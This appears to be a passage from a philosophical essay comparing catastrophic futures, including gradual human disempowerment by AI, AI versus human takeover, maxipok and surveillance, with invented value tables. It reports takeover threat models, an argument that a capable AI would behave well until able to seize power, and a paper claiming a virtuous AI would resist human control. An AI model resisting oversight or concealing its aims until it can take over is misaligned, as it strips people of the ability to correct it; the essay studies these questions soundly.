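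In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most production is by people and for people. If AI systems could do almost every job better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to companies that didn't. AI systems can also be copied and work without rest, and they currently face few of the taxes and rules that apply to employment. Companies and workers that expected this change would invest less in human skills, which would speed it up. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Unless somebody redistributed the profits, people would then have little to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

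Culture has also depended on people to spread it, so ideas and customs that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear too. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed most cultural works, harmful ideas could keep spreading after ruining their human followers. Human culture could still flourish within a small part of the wider culture. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever because of modern tools but remain marginal within modern states.

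Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has encouraged many of them to educate their people and grant them political rights. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies and had automated its police and army would lose this incentive. Some states that live mainly off oil already depend less on their citizens, who tend to be less involved in politics. In an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that citizens would become a liability to the state. With no work to withhold, people could only demand a larger share of what AI produced, and governments that restricted civil liberties might gain an advantage over those that tolerated such demands.

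The state could act as a check on the economy by taxing AI profits and paying everyone a generous income, but people would then depend entirely on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. All of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that losing control to AI could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, or even grow richer, while AI systems make nearly all the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. Comfortable but powerless survival is relative disempowerment that becomes permanent.

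This argument explains why people might hand over control better than it explains why they couldn't take it back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people, those people would keep some leverage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people could delegate many decisions and still be able to replace the systems that made them. By their definition, humanity can be permanently disempowered even if people survive and prosper, but only if it has no realistic way to regain its influence. Automated policing is the strongest reason to think permanent disempowerment could happen, since a state that could predict and stop every protest would be very hard to reform from below.

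### What happens to everything else

However people lost control, the value of the outcome on the total view would depend largely on whether people live well and whether the AI uses the remaining resources for anything of value. The table compares the cases, assuming that people get 10 of the 1,000 units of life in the flourishing future and that the AI has room for the other 990. People have a net welfare of 7 per unit if they live well and −2 if they live badly, as under brutal totalitarianism. The AI's share is either worth nothing, as good per unit as flourishing, or as bad per unit as astronomical suffering.

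| | AI's share is worthless | AI's share is full of happy minds | AI's share is full of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live well | +70 | +7,990 | −7,850 |
| People live badly | −20 | +7,900 | −7,940 |

How people live changes the total by 90 units, while what the AI does with the rest of the galaxy changes it by up to 15,840. If the AI fills its share with machinery that calculates digits of pi and feels nothing, the future is worth 99% less than the flourishing one, even though people live comfortably in their reserve. If it fills its share with minds as happy as people in the flourishing future, almost nothing is lost.

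Greaves accepts the second conclusion even for cases in which humans disappear. She argues that if AI systems with our intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She adds in a footnote that the AI systems need not be able to feel anything, provided they create large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

Her test for an existential catastrophe gives a rough idea of how much value the AI would have to create for its takeover not to count as one. Suppose that before the takeover we expected a flourishing future, and that an event counts if it loses more than 90% as much value as extinction would. The takeover would stop counting once the AI used about 9% of its share for lives as good as those in the flourishing future. With a threshold of 50%, it would have to use about half.

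It would be very hard to check whether an AI had met this condition, because a machine that said it was happy might feel nothing, and a future full of such machines could look exactly like a successful one. If there is a 10% chance that the AI's apparently happy minds are conscious, the expected value of the future is 70 + 0.1 × 7,920 = 862. That is more than ten times the value of the comfortable reserve alone, but still a loss of 89%. A person who accepts the total view and is unsure about machine consciousness should therefore regard even the most promising takeover as a serious gamble.

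AI successors might also continue some of the things people value besides welfare. A system trained on centuries of human writing could carry on our mathematics or music, which a species that evolved after us would have to discover for itself. But on a view like Frick's, which values humanity itself, nothing its successors achieved would fully make up for its loss.

Whether comfortable powerlessness is a near-total loss also depends on how much room the AI leaves for people. If it left a billion people the whole Earth for another billion years, they would live 1,000 units of life, at 10^15 years per unit. With a welfare of 7 per unit, that future would be worth 7,000, which is 12.5% less than flourishing there for the same time. It would be a near-total loss only in comparison with a civilization that could have spread far beyond Earth. So people who would be satisfied with a long, happy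 future on this planet need some reason other than lost welfare to call this outcome a catastrophe.

### Is losing self-government a catastrophe in itself?

The most obvious reason it might be a catastrophe is that people would no longer govern themselves. Kulveit and colleagues say that even if life got no worse than it is now, humanity would lose enormous potential, since it could no longer use resources for goals it chose. Freedom-based accounts support this, because on those accounts people with a kind master are still not free.

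People might also come to depend on AI in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI assistants, argues that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, however good its intentions. In the extreme case, people might become "substrates" through which AI lives. The paper cites a 2024 work by Temple that called this "the death of our humanity". If people's tastes, friendships and opinions came from machines, their lives might be much less valuable than they felt, and a welfare figure of 7 would be too high.

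*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) starts from an Aristotelian theory that highly intelligent beings flourish only if they can pursue complex projects of their own and resist arbitrary interference. The paper concludes that a truly virtuous and very powerful AI would resist human control. Such an AI might let us flourish, perhaps in areas suited to our abilities, but whether we did would not be entirely up to us. The theory also covers people, so if it is right, people who had permanently lost the ability to resist arbitrary interference could be comfortable without fully flourishing.

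However, having power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who sets the players' training and positions with their consent and for their benefit. If humanity chose AI administrators in a fair vote and could dismiss them, it would still be in charge in the way that matters. A permanent arrangement is different because the people who agreed to it could not consent for their descendants.

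The size of the loss also depends on who governed before. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from the loss of democratic control. Under harsh totalitarianism, an AI that overthrew the ruler and looked after everyone would take very little self-government from most people, though it would take away their chance of gaining it. Even in today's democracies, a single voter has almost no influence over the direction of civilization, but human choices have shaped that direction so far, and after an AI takeover they no longer would.

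These arguments make a reasonable case that comfortable powerlessness would be a catastrophe, but they do little to show that it would be worse than extinction, which also ends self-government. If only self-government mattered, the two outcomes would be equally bad. If people's friendships or pleasures had any value too, survival would be better. To rank survival lower, someone would have to think that being ruled was bad enough to cancel everything good in those lives, or more than 7 units of welfare for every unit of life. That is hard to believe about people who love their families and enjoy their days.

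### Rule by a few people or rule by AI

A human dictator with AI could disempower everyone else just as completely. Davidson (2025) compares the two in a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, and leans towards thinking AI rule would be less bad.

His first reason is that human and AI values come from different sources. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people can still get away with both. Developers train AI systems to be helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor their behaviour far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's. Davidson thought the AI systems of early 2025 were already nicer and more patient than most people.

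But the comparison should be between the kind of person and the kind of AI that would seize power. A person who did so would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might want revenge or enjoy causing pain. An AI that did so would clearly not have learned to accept human control, so its developers' efforts to make it safe would have failed, but Davidson thinks it may still have learned to care about human well-being. He also expects AI rulers to make fewer disastrous blunders, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

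He himself gives several reasons for doubt. We know roughly what people want, and most of them like happiness, games and friendship, but an AI's values could be almost anything. Future systems will probably learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward progress and efficiency rather than kindness. An AI driven by progress and efficiency might fill the future with well-organised activity of no value to anyone.

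Readers on the forum LessWrong challenged Davidson in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought he was right if it is easy to give AI systems the values we intend and wrong if it is hard, and expected newer training methods to make it harder. Another argued that good behaviour in training proves little, because a capable AI would behave well until it had a chance to take over, whatever its goal. This seems the most serious objection, because Davidson's case relies on how AI systems behave while people can still correct them, but his question is how they would behave once people cannot.

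Another commenter argued that an AI ruler would be much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since almost nobody wants to wipe out humanity. People mostly want things from other people, such as love, admiration or fear, so even a tyrant needs subjects. Someone replied that no human has ever held unlimited power. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler who could replace everyone with AI systems would not, and might prefer their company. The first commenter answered that conditions could still improve as long as a dictator's subjects survived. Russell made this argument against Hook, but it is weaker if a ruler with advanced AI could live indefinitely or leave an AI with his aims in charge.

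Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Suppose that a human ruler has a 20% chance of bringing about a future as good as flourishing and a 5% chance of causing astronomical suffering, while an AI ruler has a 10% chance of the first and no chance of the second. Suppose also that all other outcomes have zero value and that the welfare of AI minds counts as much as ours.

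| | Symmetric view | Suffering counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Human ruler | +1,200 | −100 |
| AI ruler | +800 | +600 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

On the symmetric view, the human ruler is better than the AI because he is more likely to create something wonderful. If suffering counts three times as much, his small chance of causing it makes him worse than extinction, while the AI is still better than extinction. The figure for the AI also depends on the welfare of its minds. If they felt nothing, rule by the AI would be about as good or bad as extinction on both views, unless it also looked after people.

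Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for people who give great weight to suffering and think AI systems can have good lives. But it assumes that an AI ruler is very unlikely to cause vast suffering. Sadism may be rare in AI systems, but an AI could also cause suffering as a by-product of its other aims.

### Would an AI in control keep people alive?

People can live comfortably under AI rule only if the AI lets them live. Dung explains why an AI might want to disempower humanity, but it would need a further reason to kill everyone. Once people could no longer interfere with the AI, its main remaining reason to kill them would be that they used land, energy and materials it wanted for something else.

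An AI might give up little by sparing humans. On the invented numbers, it would give up 1% of the available life, and the share would be far smaller if it could use the resources of other star systems. Even a faint concern for humans, left over from training, might then be enough to save us, just as people's fondness for pandas has been enough to save pandas. But pandas are unusually popular, and humans have unintentionally driven many other species to extinction by taking over their habitats. Sparing people would also require the largest sacrifice at the beginning, when the AI had no resources beyond Earth.

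After a sudden takeover, a single AI system could be generous to people because it would have no rivals. If people lost influence gradually instead, many AI systems and the companies using them might still be competing, and one that left good land to people could lose out to one that built on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might find food and energy ever harder to afford, while markets stopped maintaining the supply chains people need. They conclude that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their paper, says humans are unlikely to survive it for long.

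Bales adds that people who care whether humanity continues make many of today's important decisions, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. But he allows that some AI systems might care about people and set up institutions to restrain the others. An AI that didn't care might still find people useful, though probably not for long if machines could do every job better.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a disaster is not the same as extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts that all of them will die has to explain why none could adapt or escape. If an AI wanted every part of the Earth's surface, the explanation would be that people had nowhere left to go. If it merely stopped looking after people, it might leave some of them farming in places it had no use for, an outcome much like permanent pre-industrial survival.

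On the total view, it hardly matters whether the AI spares people. If the AI's aims are worthless, sparing people adds 70 units of welfare to a future that has already lost nearly everything. If it is creating minds happier than ours, sparing people makes the future slightly worse, because the AI could have used our 10 units of resources for minds with a welfare of 8 instead of 7. Traditional utilitarianism has the same problem when it implies that we should kill people to replace them with happier ones. But on person-affecting views, the deaths of everyone alive at the takeover would matter far more than any happy minds the AI might create.

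## Does a mediocre future lose most of the value at stake?

When AI takes control, nearly all the value depends on what happens to the resources that people don't get. People who kept control could waste those resources too. The mediocre future contains no obvious catastrophe, but its total in the invented figures is only 500, compared with 8,000 for flourishing. If the real gap is that large, a future its inhabitants were proud of could lose almost as much value as extinction would. If the gap is much smaller, avoiding catastrophe may be nearly all that matters.

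### A rule that recognises two outcomes

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people acting out of impartial concern for humanity should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defends the rule by the number of lives at stake. If Earth has room for 10^16 future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 10^8 lives, a hundred times as many as rescuing a million people. Like Kavka, he rejects maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Since some risk of extinction remains whatever we do, he thinks maximin implies that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

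Maxipok ignores how good an OK outcome is, which does no harm if all OK outcomes are about equally good. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi test this assumption, which they call Dichotomy, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (summarised in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*). Dichotomy holds that possible futures cluster around two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can move a future out of both clusters. MacAskill and Assadi accept that we can change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two. Together with Dichotomy, these two assumptions imply Maxipok.

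The invented outcomes nearly fit this picture. Flourishing and recovered collapse are close to 8,000, and the next best outcome, the mediocre future, is at 500. Only astronomical suffering, at −8,000, belongs to neither cluster. But this gap comes from the choice of examples, so it is no evidence that real futures have the same gap.

### Two ways to improve the future

Forethought splits the impact of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which we waste whatever time or money we have, and x marks the action. The impact of the action is

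(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first part, "existential impact", comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second, "trajectory impact", comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, and the future would be worth 4,000 on average if we avoided it. An action that raised these to 81% and 4,200 would have an existential impact of 0.01 × 4,000 = 40 and a trajectory impact of 0.81 × 200 = 162.

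Maxipok implies that, in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that is close to the best overall is also close to the best on existential impact alone. The example shows how that could be false. An action could even have a positive existential impact but a negative total impact, as in Forethought's case of a world government that prevents extinction but makes every later century slightly worse.

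Like maxipok, the formula treats all catastrophes alike, so replacing certain astronomical suffering with extinction would change neither P nor K.

### Would good societies converge on the best one?

One defence of Dichotomy is that societies above some moral threshold keep improving until they are close to ideal. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best track over time. Forethought compares this idea to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. It takes Bostrom's suggestion to mean that a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90% of it.

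An immortal dictator is a hard case for this defence. He has no rivals and faces no evolutionary pressure, so the future depends on what he wants. He might work out what is valuable and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he could avoid them.

A better argument for convergence relies on wealth. Suppose a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. The function f flattens as x grows, but g rises in a straight line. If f(x) is 100 × ln(x) and g(y) is 0.001 × y, she spends the first 100,000 on herself and everything after that on doing good. If she has a billion, she spends 99.99% of it on doing good. Future people may be extremely rich, so even those with only a faint wish to do good could spend nearly all their resources on it.

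This shows that the desires that never level off will get the resources, and those need not be desires to do good. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems for its own sake. The wish to be the richest person alive levels off for whoever wins, but a population full of people with that wish could compete for resources without limit. Others might sincerely try to do good but hold the wrong moral view, and spend their fortunes building endless temples to their god. I would need a separate reason to expect good aims to be the ones that grow.

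### Is there a limit to how good a future can be?

Dichotomy might also hold if value has a ceiling. On a bounded version of the total view, we add up everyone's welfare and then apply a function that levels off towards a maximum. If the maximum is low, most futures without a catastrophe come close to it.

Forethought gives "common-sense utopia" as an example of a future that seems close to the best possible. A hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Intuitively, we shouldn't give up this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

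The table shows the values of the invented outcomes when goodness has a ceiling. If an outcome's net total S is above zero, its value is 1 − e^(−S/200), which stays below 1. Below zero, the value is S/200, so there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be.

| Outcome | Net total | Share of flourishing's value, total view | Share with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +8,000 | 100% | 100% |
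| Recovered collapse | +7,920 | 99% | 100% |
| Mediocre future | +500 | 6% | 92% |
| Harsh totalitarianism | +100 | 1% | 39% |
| Comfortable powerlessness | +70 | 1% | 30% |
| Permanent pre-industrial survival | +10 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Brutal totalitarianism | −200 | −2.5% | −100% |
| Astronomical suffering | −8,000 | −100% | −4,000% |

With this ceiling, the mediocre future loses only 8% of the value at stake. But the outcomes don't fall into two clean clusters, because harsh totalitarianism and comfortable powerlessness are now well between them.

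The ceiling also has to be at the right height. If it is too high, most futures fall far short of it, and if it is so low that the world has nearly reached it already, a long future adds little. To make a difference in practice, the ceiling must also apply to the value that humanity itself adds. If it instead limits the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilizations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny, almost straight stretch of the curve, and the bounded view ranks our options much as the total view does.

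### A ceiling on good and no floor under bad

Forethought argues that badness, unlike goodness, has no limit. In a "common-sense infernotopia", the resources of the whole solar system support enormous numbers of beings through long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose someone had a technology that would either end civilization painlessly before this happened or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, they should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. That threshold is at least plausible, whereas a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem nearly ten times better.

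Combining a ceiling with no floor makes survival look like a bad bet. In the table, a chance of astronomical suffering above 1 in 41 would rank survival below extinction even if every other future was as good as flourishing. Forethought's version uses the whole accessible universe, which contains roughly 10^22 star systems. If a utopia around one star is already close to the maximum value of 1, a universe devoted entirely to suffering is worth less than −10^22. If p is the chance of that outcome, the expected value of survival is at most about

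1 − p × 10^22

This is negative once p exceeds 1 in 10^22, and nobody could be confident that p is smaller than that. So the view meant to support maxipok may instead imply that we should promote extinction.

The argument succeeds against anyone who defends maxipok with a ceiling like this, but it is a weaker reason to believe that survival is bad. A ceiling is attractive partly because it stops tiny chances of enormous value from dominating our decisions, yet in this argument a tiny chance of enormous badness dominates them. Someone who distrusts reasoning from tiny chances of enormous value could distrust this argument too, and ignore a chance of 1 in 10^22. That wouldn't deal with smaller and likelier hells, though. If a hell filled a billion star systems, the argument would need only about a one in a billion chance of it.

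Adding a floor would block the argument, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it has terrible implications. If the world were already near the floor, any amount of further misery would make it hardly any worse, so a modest amount of extra happiness could justify that misery.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The third defence of Dichotomy, which doesn't rely on convergence or a ceiling, is that the best way of using matter and energy produces vastly more value than almost any other likely use. Forethought calls the hypothetical best product "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be whatever computer hardware produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization that mass-produced it would have an enormously valuable future, and almost any other future would be worth close to nothing by comparison. In Forethought's precise version, ordinary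 good uses of resources average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

Whether a mediocre future loses most of the value at stake depends on how the best uses of matter compare with the uses future people are likely to choose. The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't show that most of the value would be lost, since almost none of them is a working car either, and General Motors reliably makes cars.

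The evidence on how much better the best experiences are than ordinary ones is thin and mixed. Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about his epileptic seizures. In a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too.

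Forethought also proposes a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most of us would probably take the guarantee, which suggests we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best we have had. But we may be unable to imagine how good it could be. We would expect evolution to make pain more intense than joy, since an animal can lose all its future offspring in minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds with a different origin might be capable of far greater joy.

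Forethought remains agnostic about the claim but argues that, even if true, it wouldn't establish Dichotomy, because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If groups that want to produce valorium control 30% of the resources, the future achieves about 30% of the possible value, even if the rest is worthless. Small changes in who controls which resources would then matter without causing or preventing any catastrophe. This objection also works against convergence if some groups never converge, and it seems the strongest in the paper.

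A final defence of maxipok is that only extinction has lasting effects, so the effects of other attempts to improve the future will fade. Forethought replies that AI could preserve institutions indefinitely, and that star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them. It adds that this defence would support a narrower rule than maxipok, one that protects only the survival of civilization. An AI takeover that killed everyone would not violate that rule if the AI carried on a civilization of its own.

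### How narrow is the target?

Even if futures vary continuously in value, most of them might still be close to the bottom. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue roughly this in *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. The best feasible future is roughly what we would get if things went better than in 99.99% of cases.

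They point out that a society can be wealthy, free and contented and still make an enormous moral mistake. It might fill space with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy, which would lose nearly all the possible value if those things matter. Or it might give people rich lives full of striving when only bliss mattered. It might stay small when it could have been vast, or let a few early claimants take the galaxy. Whatever the society does will often look catastrophic on some reasonable view.

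Their simple model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 6% as much as that one-in-a-thousand future, which is coincidentally the same as the mediocre future's share of flourishing.

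The model explains well how one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future, but its numbers depend on how many factors we list. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10^−20 of the value of a near-best one. Improving the future would then be astronomically more important than surviving.

The gap between 6% and the figure in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* is a reason to distrust the model's estimate of how much value is lost, since the result depends on how we split or merge the factors. The factors probably aren't independent either, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would be more likely to share out space sensibly.

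Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most moral theories are "fussy", meaning that they count few futures as mostly great. On the total view, this follows from scale. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Theories that put a ceiling on value can also be fussy. If they cap the good and the bad separately before combining them, one bad star system among 10^22 good ones can cancel more than half the value of the whole. A theory that subtracts bad from good before applying the ceiling is less fussy. But on that theory, adding one common-sense utopia to a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would lift that future from being as bad as extinction to mostly great.

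A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal make an aircraft, yet aircraft are everywhere because people set out to build them. So the case for expecting a mediocre future also requires that people won't aim at the best one, or won't agree on what it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people probably won't, for reasons much like those against convergence.

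### The arithmetic of surviving and flourishing

MacAskill compares how much we could gain by raising our chance of surviving with how much we could gain by improving the future if we survive. Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and the future would then be worth 10% as much as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as the best feasible one if we survive would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. The first three rows of the table use Forethought's figures, and the last row adds a case where the world is more dangerous.

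| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 45% | 9 |

The two gains are equal when the two percentages are equal, so if the value is 10%, survival offers the larger gain only if our chance of surviving is below 10%. MacAskill adds that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average, which lowers the value of saving it.

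The comparison assumes that we could solve either problem completely, but nobody can. If we can only make smaller improvements, cutting the 20% risk to 18% is as good as raising the value of survival by 2.5%, from 10% to 10.25%. People have some idea how to make a pandemic less likely, but very little idea how to make the next billion years 2.5% better. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

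He also gives suffering more weight than happiness, and personally estimates that it deserves 4 to 10 times as much. With the invented numbers, the mediocre future becomes worse than extinction at a weight of 1.11, and even the flourishing future does at 9. His argument for improving good futures therefore depends on expecting people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things.

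### Is a good future good enough?

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Forethought's summary, replied that maxipok is a rule of thumb and so can't be true or false. On this reading, the paper refutes only "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone acting for the general good should adopt the rule. Bostrom did call it a rule of thumb at best. But we can still judge a rule of thumb by how often it misleads people, and Forethought objects that maxipok does so in some of the most important decisions.

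A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought the discussion skipped ahead to a Star Trek future, and argued that if existential risk is especially high in the coming years, we should reduce it first. That makes sense if the work of improving the future can wait, but less so if the same years also settle who controls advanced AI and space, since people may not get another chance to influence that.

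The most basic reply is that common-sense utopia would be good enough. If it lasted a billion years with a steady population of a hundred billion, its people would live 10^20 years in total, a hundred times as many as in the invented flourishing future. That is a hundred-trillionth of the 10^34 years that Bostrom thinks the accessible universe could hold. Whether this future is a triumph or a near-total loss depends on which comparison we make. For people who care about those now alive, or about humanity continuing as a free and decent society, leaving other galaxies empty isn't much of a loss.

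Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that our sense of "good enough" is unreliable. People often believe that one more thing would make their lives nearly ideal, then raise their standards when they get it. Someone living in common-sense utopia might also notice how much better things could be. This is a good reason to doubt our imaginations, but it doesn't show that the further improvements would be worth risking everything for. They also distinguish hoping for a gamble from choosing to take it, since it may be wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people.

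They illustrate the stakes with two options. The safe one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The table shows the results using their illustrative values, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. It assumes the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

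| View | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on value | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Someone who finds all three views equally likely could average the rows, which strongly favours the safe option. But that assumes the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible ways of comparing the views give the first one more influence, but they draw no firm conclusion. One of these methods narrowly favours the safe option and another strongly favours the ambitious one. Until there is a better method, the safe option seems more defensible, because it beats extinction on all three views, while the ambitious one is a disaster on the third.

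## What if lowering the risk of extinction raises the risk of something worse?

Some measures that would reduce the risk of extinction could make permanent tyranny more likely. A government that watched everyone might stop a terrorist from releasing an engineered plague, but it might also be impossible to overthrow. Whether such a measure is worth having depends on how much it changes each risk and how bad the tyranny would be compared with extinction.

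### Surveillance against easily made weapons

The best-known argument for strong protection is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and so far nobody has drawn one. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gains two abilities it now lacks: reliably stopping individuals from committing hugely destructive crimes, and reliably making states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.

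Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people, and the police would have to catch them before they acted. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" for this purpose. Everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

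Bostrom treats protection as one reason for surveillance and global government, and says its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not recommend them on balance, though readers often think he does. He warns that such a system could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. But he doubts that we can safely wait for the danger to appear, because the recipe for a weapon might spread in days and the system would take years to build. If we built it early and left it on standby, we would have what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it.

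Some critics doubt that surveillance would protect us. A state able to stop a plague might not try, or might release one itself to stay in power, and vaccines or masks might work better. Defenders of Bostrom reply that a black ball is by definition a technology that such remedies don't stop in time, and that masks would have to reach nearly everyone to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The reply is fair, but nobody can be sure in advance which inventions are black balls, so a government could use the same argument to justify surveillance against weapons that masks would have stopped.

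Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that tyranny can also increase the number of people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The novel isn't evidence of how common this is, but the effect might matter even if it is fairly rare. If a surveillance state tripled the number of would-be attackers, it would have to stop more than two-thirds of them to make the world safer.

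Ćirković would rather act earlier, by mapping which technologies lead to which others so that researchers can identify the black-ball technologies and avoid developing them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. But a good map would also show attackers where to look.

If the world accepted intense surveillance for a few dangerous decades, it might not be able to dismantle it afterward. Forethought argues that a dictator who secured power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and if advanced AI arrived during those twenty years, he could use it to make his rule permanent.

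### A world government that costs 5%

In an example from Forethought, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at every later time.

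If a future without the world government is worth 1, refusing to form it has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and forming it has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. With the invented numbers, these values are 7,920 and 7,600. Under maxipok, forming the world government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The example assumes that the 5% loss lasts and that the risk is confined to this century. If people could abolish the government after a tenth of the future had passed, the loss would be only 0.5%, and forming it would be better. If the risk returned every century and only a world government could remove it, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without one, which is already worse than keeping 95% of the value for certain. So people who agree about the value of freedom could still disagree about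 the world government if they expect the danger to last for different lengths of time.

### How much extra risk is worth accepting?

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose a policy moves a probability d from extinction, worth 0, to flourishing, worth V. It also moves a probability b from flourishing to a bad future, worth W. The gain is d × V and the loss is b × (V − W), so the policy is worth it only if

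d / b > (V − W) / V

If the bad future is brutal totalitarianism, the threshold on the invented numbers is 8,200 / 8,000, or about 1.03, so the policy must remove slightly more extinction risk than the tyranny risk it adds. The table gives the threshold for several bad futures and weights on suffering.

| Bad future | Suffering counts equally | Counts three times as much | Counts five times as much |
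|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre future | 0.94 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Harsh totalitarianism | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Brutal totalitarianism | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Astronomical suffering | 2 | 5.3 | 12 |

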